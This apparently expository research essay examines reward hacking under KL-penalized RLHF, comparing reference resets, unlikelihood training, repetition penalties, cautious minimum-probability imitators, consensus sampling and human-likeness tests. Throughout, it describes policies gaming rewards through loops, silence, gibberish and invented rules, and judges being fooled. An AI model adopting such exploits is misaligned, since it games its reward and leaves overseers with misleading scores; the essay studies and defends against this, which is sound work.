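In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r/β), so after i rounds the optimum is B times exp(i·r/β). Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is also the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/i. The table applies this formula to the earlier example of a model that comments on poems, where B gives wild praise a probability of 0.001, praise earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.2.

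| Training round | Share of praise | KL from the current reference, in nats | KL from the original B, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 95.7% | 1.78 | 6.43 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 0.04 | 6.90 |

The policy seems to hardly move in the third round, although it praises every poem. Resets can also create reference errors that B never had. If people praise one poem in a thousand, B is exactly right, but the reference for the second round gives praise a probability of 12.9 percent, which is a reference error of 4.9 nats.

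The experiments went better than this theory suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a large reward model as the gold judge. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
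| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight did as well as the resets, so a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to training settling between resets. After the reward leveled off in each round, the gradients shrank and the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's current summaries, so the next round started with a more accurate reward.

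In a second experiment, on general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for the other two. The method also depends on the reward being accurate in the region where training settles. The researchers warn that gradient regularization could favor a broad region where the reward is wrong, and the same may be true of resets.

These results weaken the assumption that a policy stays good because it stays near the original B. They don't show whether the policies stayed close to human writing, because the gold judge was itself a model. To estimate how much reward hacking comes from B's errors, a developer who uses resets has to keep the original B and measure the KL from it, because the reported KL restarts near zero after each reset.

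### A test of where the blame lies

To settle the question, researchers need the policy's hacked outputs, the frozen reference model, human responses to the same kind of prompt, and human judges.

The simplest method is to pick one pattern, such as a garbled phrase, and count how often it appears in the policy's outputs, in samples from B and in the human responses. Researchers should sample from B at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, because the penalty is computed from that full distribution. Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples from B contain the pattern and none of 10,000 human stories do. A policy that always produces the pattern must then have a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from B. With 95 percent confidence, people produce the pattern fewer than 3 times in 10,000, so the policy's divergence from the human distribution is at least 8.1 nats. B's log-probability for the pattern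 is therefore at least 3.5 nats too high.

Counting examples in human texts becomes impractical for rare patterns. Showing that a pattern has a surprisal of at least 10 nats in human writing requires about 66,000 texts with no examples of it, and showing 20 nats requires about 1.5 billion.

When counts are no longer informative, researchers can estimate the total KL from the probabilities that π and B give to the policy's outputs. A second model, trained separately on different data, can then serve as a proxy for H. Suppose the hacked outputs average −60 nats under B and −90 under the second model, while human responses average −250 and −245. B's log-probability is 30 nats higher than the second model's on the hacked text but 5 nats lower on the human text. The 35-nat difference suggests that B overestimates the probability of the hacked text in particular.

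The second model could share B's mistakes. Two models trained on similar web pages may both overrate loops, so a difference of zero wouldn't rule out errors in B. Human judges can catch some of these shared errors. They would read a mix of human responses, samples from B and hacked outputs, without knowing which is which, and say whether a person could plausibly have written each one in that situation. They should also rate each response's quality, since the invented rule fooled two strong language models.

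We can then tell which row of the first table a run belongs in by comparing the KL from B with the reward gain divided by β. For a run without a penalty, the same numbers show what penalty weight would have stopped the exploit, and whether it would have worked only with a better reference.

Researchers could already do much of this. Liu, Ackermann, Motwani and their colleagues all started from models that anyone can download, so others could repeat the training, save the odd outputs and score them under the original weights.

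## Can the imitation model be corrected or made more cautious?

Developers can correct the imitation model B only partly. They can make particular kinds of junk much less probable under it, but nobody has built a language model that reliably avoids giving too much probability to outputs people never produce. One theoretical design would avoid this error, under a strong assumption, by using the lowest probability that any plausible model of human behavior gives to an output. Researchers have tried only simple methods related to that design, mostly in small tests.

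### More data and larger models

Training on more data reduces these errors only slowly. In the experiment by LeBrun and colleagues, the model still assigned too much probability to scrambled strings after training on 30 times as much data, and loops persist in models with 120 billion parameters. Even if the share of junk in B fell in direct proportion to the amount of data, ten times as much data would add only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL that an optimizer needs to produce junk every time.

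Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect slow progress. After an unprecedented event, the bound on the KL an optimizer needs to steer their ideal predictor toward high reward depends on the length of the event's shortest description, not on the amount of training data. More data helps only because the simplest events have already happened, so new ones take longer to describe. The paper proves that the length of the shortest description of an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. So the KL limit needed to keep the optimizer away from near-maximal reward hardly rises as data accumulates.

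Nobody can build the predictor in this proof, so the proof gives no rate for real models. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, where developers with enormous datasets still encounter road conditions missing from their data.

### Training against known junk

Ordinary imitation training raises the probability of what people wrote and lowers everything else only as a side effect. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, also directly lowers the probability of tokens that the developers list as mistakes. At each step, the loss is

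−ln B(x) − λ · Σ ln( 1 − B(c) ), summed over the listed tokens c

where x is the token that a person actually wrote next and λ sets the strength of the correction. The new term is zero when B gives a listed token no probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches one.

Welleck and colleagues listed every token that had already appeared in the passage, apart from the correct next one. They then trained the model on its own writing for only 1,500 more updates. It continued a passage by greedy search, and the loss penalized each token that belonged to a repeated sequence.

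In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on a small GPT-2 and added their own method, which compares the correct token directly with the 60 tokens before it. The table shows how many four-token sequences were repeats under greedy search, and the perplexity on human text.

| Training | Repeats, Welleck | Perplexity, Welleck | Repeats, Jiang | Perplexity, Jiang |
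|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 | 50.9% | 18.0 |
| Unlikelihood on human text | 28.3% | 26.9 | 33.9% | 18.9 |
| Unlikelihood on human text and the model's own writing | 5.8% | 26.7 | 14.4% | 18.9 |
| Contrastive method | not tested | not tested | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | 1.1% | |

Unlikelihood training removed most of the repetition but made prediction slightly worse. It worked best when the training included text the model had written. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the resulting model's text to the ordinary model's 82 percent of the time. The method was less reliable for Jiang and colleagues, who had to cut the learning rate to a tenth to stop the model from writing ungrammatical repetitions.

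Greedy search depends only on which token ranks first, so these results don't show how much the KL changed, but the change could be large. In the earlier example, a loop of 24 repeats had a KL of about 10 nats. If retraining kept the probability of every repeated token at 0.5, the same loop would have a KL of 166 nats.

When unlikelihood training makes loops less probable, other text becomes more probable. Jiang and colleagues argue that this can include tokens that are neither correct nor on the list of penalized tokens. The gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive supports this. With λ = 1, when a penalized token has a probability above 0.5, the update raises the score of every other token in the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense. An imitation model corrected this way could become harder to exploit with loops but easier to exploit with gibberish.

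The correction can also go too far. The contrastive method left less repetition than human text has, and it raised perplexity on 50-token passages from 26.0 to 64.0. A reference model corrected this way would discourage some repetition that people do produce, such as a refrain.

The new term does little to suppress rare junk, because it pushes down a listed token's score in proportion to the token's current probability. The push is strong inside a loop, where that probability is close to one, but about a thousand times weaker for junk with a probability of one in a thousand. An optimizer needs only 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the imitation model to produce that junk every time.

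The most serious limit is that the list contains only mistakes somebody has thought of. The list that Welleck and colleagues used includes repeated tokens, but not empty replies, invented platform rules or stray characters from other alphabets. Developers could add each of these after finding it, but when Baldo and colleagues repaired a reward model that way, the policy mostly found other habits to exploit. A repaired imitation model would probably have the same problem.

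There is still some reason to repair the reference model before reward training rather than rely on the reward to discourage loops. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Rewriting or Reweighting?*) traced the internal activity linked to repetition in 23 open models. Training on examples substantially changed the structure of that activity, while training on rewards mostly kept the structure and changed how often or how strongly the models used it. If this holds generally, a model that stops looping because of a reward may still have the mechanism for looping, and a later reward could reactivate it.

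### Repetition penalties during sampling

Much of the software that runs language models discourages repetition while it generates text. DRY, the method that Weidmann and colleagues tested, checks whether a candidate token would extend an exact copy of an earlier passage. If the copy is already n tokens long and n is above a threshold L, the software subtracts m · b^(n−L) from the token's score before converting scores into probabilities. If m is 1, b is 1.5 and L is 4, a token that would continue a ten-token copy loses 11.4 points, which turns odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the repeat into about 1 to 900.

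Across the three smallest models in the test, DRY cut the share of tokens that continue an earlier sequence from 12.4 to 6.5 percent. Lowering the scores of random tokens equally often left the share at 12.1 percent, so the reduction depended on matching earlier text. Banning repeated sequences lowered the share further, to 4.3 percent, but reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on knowledge and mathematics tests by at least ten points.

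None of this changes the probabilities that a KL penalty uses. If developers train a policy against the raw imitation model and add DRY only at deployment, looping still adds very little KL during training. Users might not see the loops, but the policy would have learned to earn reward by looping.

Developers could instead compute the penalty from the adjusted probabilities. With the settings above, the token that continues a ten-token copy would be penalized 6.8 nats instead of 0.01, and the penalty per token would rise as the copy grew. A policy could avoid this by changing a word every few tokens so that no exact copy exceeded the threshold.

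DRY would also fail to penalize a silent teacher. To protect the layout of chats and lists, it normally stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A transcript of empty turns contains almost nothing except speaker labels, colons and line breaks, so no repeated sequence would grow long enough to lower any score.

### The lowest plausible probability

An ideal predictor gives junk a positive probability because it averages over many candidate models of the person. It weights each candidate by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted the person since. A single candidate that assigns a high probability to an action can be enough to make the action's average probability substantial.

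*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the weighted average of the candidate models' probabilities with their minimum. Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give an action probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00001. The weighted average is 0.033, so making the action certain requires a KL divergence of 3.4 nats from the imitation model. With the minimum, 0.00001, it requires 11.5 nats.

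The minimum can't cover every conceivable model, because at least one will always give the action zero probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rank the models by weight and keep only those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.

| α | Candidates kept | Lowest probability | KL to force the action, in nats |
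|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Only the first | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | The first two | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | All three | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

This imitator is used as a reference because, if the human policy H is one of the candidates kept, the minimum is never higher than H's own probability for any action in any situation. The reference error is therefore never positive, and the log ratio of the policy to the minimum is at least as large as the log ratio of the policy to H. Cohen and colleagues conclude that every policy within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of H. If a person would never take some action, any policy with a finite KL from the imitator never takes it either.

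This argument depends on H staying among the candidates that are kept. If H starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. If w is one in a million, α has to be at most 10⁻⁸ to guarantee that this chance is no more than 1 percent.

It also depends on the much stronger assumption that H is one of the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many settings, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They think it plausible that if the best candidate rarely produces some bad event, the imitator will rarely produce it too, but they don't prove this. If all the candidates give silence too high a probability because they learned from the same damaged web pages, the minimum will also be too high.

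#### What happens to the missing probability

The lowest probabilities add up to less than one whenever the candidates disagree. The table adds two other replies to the example.

| Reply | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A question | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.49999 | 0.29 |
| Silence | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
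| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

In the remaining 21 percent of cases, the imitator asks the person to choose. Cohen and colleagues would also let a reward-trained policy ask instead of acting. If the policy never asked, each decision like this one would add at least −ln 0.79, or 0.24 nats, to its KL, whichever action it took. After 100 such decisions the total would be at least about 24 nats, so a policy with a KL budget of 20 nats would have to ask sometimes.

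Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. But the bound is too large to be a practical guarantee. With a starting weight of one in a million and α at 10⁻⁸, it is about 2 × 10³¹ for each possible action.

A small simulation went much better. The demonstrator was a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator considered about half a million candidate models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. However, the true model was among the candidates, and each candidate consisted of only 12 numbers.

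The minimum rule gives less probability to every action in unfamiliar situations, the opposite of the Gaussian process that Rudner and colleagues used for robots. This suits a system with an unreliable reward, because such a system is safer if it stops and asks.

Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea on a language model because nobody knew a practical way to compute it, and they called for a major industry effort to find one.

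### Approximating the minimum

The obvious approximation is to train several imitation models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models that share an architecture and most of their data may make the same mistakes.

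Adding up the KL penalties from several references is simpler, but it doesn't give the minimum. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian et al., 2025) studies this objective. The weighted sum of the penalties equals, apart from a constant, a single penalty computed from a geometric average of the references. In the running example, the geometric average gives the action a probability of about 0.013 before rescaling, so forcing it takes 4.3 nats, much closer to the ordinary average's 3.4 than to the minimum's 11.5. Any reference that gives an action zero probability can still rule it out. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the experiments with this method used only two references.

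*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that runs on existing models and is close to the minimum rule. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without specifying which. In each round, the method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts no output within R rounds, it returns nothing.

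With the probabilities from the running example and s = 1, the program would accept about 1 in 2,000 of the silent replies that came up. The chance of returning silence in each round would be 1 in 100,000, exactly the lowest probability any model gives it. With s = 2, that chance would be 1 in 200. In general, the chance that the program returns any of a set of unwanted outputs is at most R times the set's average probability under the s safest models.

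Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. They used an image model to generate pictures for 30 prompts. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each one. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It returned no picture for 37 percent of the prompts when allowed one round, but always returned one when allowed four. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, and the two ordinary sources matched perfectly because their pictures came from the same model.

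Matching is a problem for language because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the overlap between them can shrink exponentially with length. The program would then return nothing almost every time. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that, when every round fails, it has a 50% chance of returning one of the outputs it rejected. This halves how often it returns nothing, but makes it somewhat less cautious where the models disagree most.

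Another way to approximate the minimum is to use an adversary. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes an agent that learns inside a simulated world chosen by a second system, the adversary. The adversary gives the agent as little reward as possible while still explaining the observed data nearly as well as the best model does. The same method might work for imitation, with a second imitation model as the adversary. It would be trained to give the policy's outputs as little probability as possible while staying within, say, 0.01 nats per response of the best model on human text.

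The arithmetic is encouraging. Removing junk that makes up 0.001 of B doesn't worsen the predictions of human text, so the adversary could lower the junk's probability without limit. An answer that people give 1 percent of the time would be protected, because lowering its probability to 0.16 percent would use up the whole 0.01 nats. The adversary would also work from the policy's actual outputs, so nobody would need to list the junk in advance.

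However, the protection would depend on human data. In a situation the data doesn't cover, the adversary could make ordinary replies improbable too, so the policy would have to ask for help constantly. A real network might also be unable to lower the probability of one kind of text without affecting others.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses a related search for cautious but plausible hypotheses to bound the probability that an action causes harm. It leaves open how to turn these bounds into practical guardrails. None of the methods in this part trains a language model with a KL penalty computed from the minimum of several references, so there is no direct evidence on whether doing so would have prevented the silent teacher.

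### Separate tests of whether text looks human

Developers could also leave B alone and add a second test. A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell two sources of text apart. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of human responses and samples from B, and let D be the probability it gives that a text is human. For a perfect discriminator,

ln( D / (1−D) ) = ln H(y) − ln B(y)

The right side is the reference error with its sign reversed. Adding β times this quantity to the reward would turn the penalty for moving away from B into a penalty for moving away from H.

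A real discriminator can learn only from the texts it trains on. Among 100,000 samples from B, junk that makes up one in a thousand samples appears about 100 times, which may be enough to learn from. Junk that makes up one in a million probably doesn't appear at all, so the discriminator can only guess how to classify it. An optimizer needs 13.8 nats of KL divergence from B to produce that junk every time, and it can search for the kinds that the discriminator mistakes for human text. Retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest outputs would catch each exploit only after the policy had found it. A discriminator may also learn to penalize harmless differences, such as unusually accurate answers.

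A gibberish penalty, which lowers the reward for text that a classifier labels meaningless, takes fewer resources but catches fewer kinds of exploits. It would probably stop the symbol clusters in the stories from Motwani and colleagues. It would miss an empty reply and the invented rule against essays, because neither contains gibberish.

A test that accepts only text with about the same average surprisal under B as human text would reject loops and gibberish on their own, but it could accept a mixture of the two. Human text averages about 2.5 nats per token under GPT-2 Large, a long loop about 0.04 and random tokens about 11, so a passage made up of 78 percent loop and 22 percent random tokens would average about 2.5 and pass.

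Another idea is to check text both token by token and through a short summary. The silent teacher's individual tokens look ordinary after the first few, but a summary such as "the teacher ignores the student throughout" would look odd.

Comparing the summaries with summaries of human texts is more useful than comparing them with summaries of B's own samples. Summaries of human texts sort an enormous number of possible texts into a few kinds that researchers can count, such as conversations with a silent teacher. A comparison with B's samples can't reveal anything new. A summary depends only on the text, so the KL between the two sets of summaries is never larger than the KL between the two sets of texts.

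The policy could then exploit the summarizer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model added praise for its own refusal, and a strong judge accepted it. A summarizer might likewise describe such a refusal as a helpful answer that follows the rules.

All these tests are more trustworthy when developers don't use them in training. Once a test's score becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to pass the test without writing like a person. Developers can reserve one test for finished models, but it becomes less trustworthy if they keep retraining until a model passes.

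### Does a human anchor rule out superhuman behavior?

Some critics object that a system held close to human behavior can't do anything people can't do. Winning at chess or curing a disease may require steps no person would take, and people can recognize a good result without being able to produce it. These critics therefore think it is better to specify which outcomes are good than to copy how people act.

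A KL limit still lets a policy outperform people, because the policy can consistently choose the best of what they would do. Suppose a project has 50 decisions, and people make the best choice at each one only one time in ten. A person would get all 50 right once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A policy that always gets them right is only 115 nats from human behavior, and no single step looks strange. In a Diplomacy tournament run by Bakhtin and colleagues, the top-rated player was an agent trained with a human anchor.

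The difficulty is that KL measures how far a policy moves from the imitation model, not whether the move is useful. A budget large enough for long, excellent work is therefore far too large to prevent short, bad work. In the same example, a total budget of 115 nats would also allow silence, which took about 20 nats, or almost any other junk.

Limiting each decision separately helps somewhat. Suppose the policy can make any action at most ten times as probable as the reference does. The 50 good choices would all remain available, while an action with a probability of one in a million could rise only to one in 100,000. But if B gives an empty reply a probability of 1 percent, the policy could raise it to 10 percent at every turn, and the chance of at least one empty reply in eight turns would be 57 percent. After one empty reply, B itself would make more of them likelier. The per-decision limit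 works only if the reference accurately predicts how people behave after a strange start.

Tight anchors can also exclude good policies in current systems. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low scores where it might be wrong. Policies trained on the ordinary reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Policies trained on this cautious reward did better without the penalty, and the good ones had moved too far from the reference for a strict penalty to allow. This approach avoids errors in B, but it depends on the reward model being cautious about the right outputs.

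Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They list the limit on superhuman ability as a weakness of their proposal and claim only a path to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance." *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an earlier agent that was cautious about its model of the world, and raises the possibility that such an agent would never become especially superhuman if it were cautious enough to be safe.

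The value of a human anchor depends on the reward. A chess program or a system that writes machine-checked proofs has a reward that is hard to fool, so it doesn't need an anchor for safety, and one would mostly hold it back. An anchor is more valuable when people can't easily check the results, as in advice, persuasion or long projects in the real world. There, a step that no person would take could be brilliant or harmful, and the reward may not distinguish the two. A policy that can ask for help can still propose such a step and let a person decide whether to allow it, but this makes the system slower and limits it to strategies it can explain.
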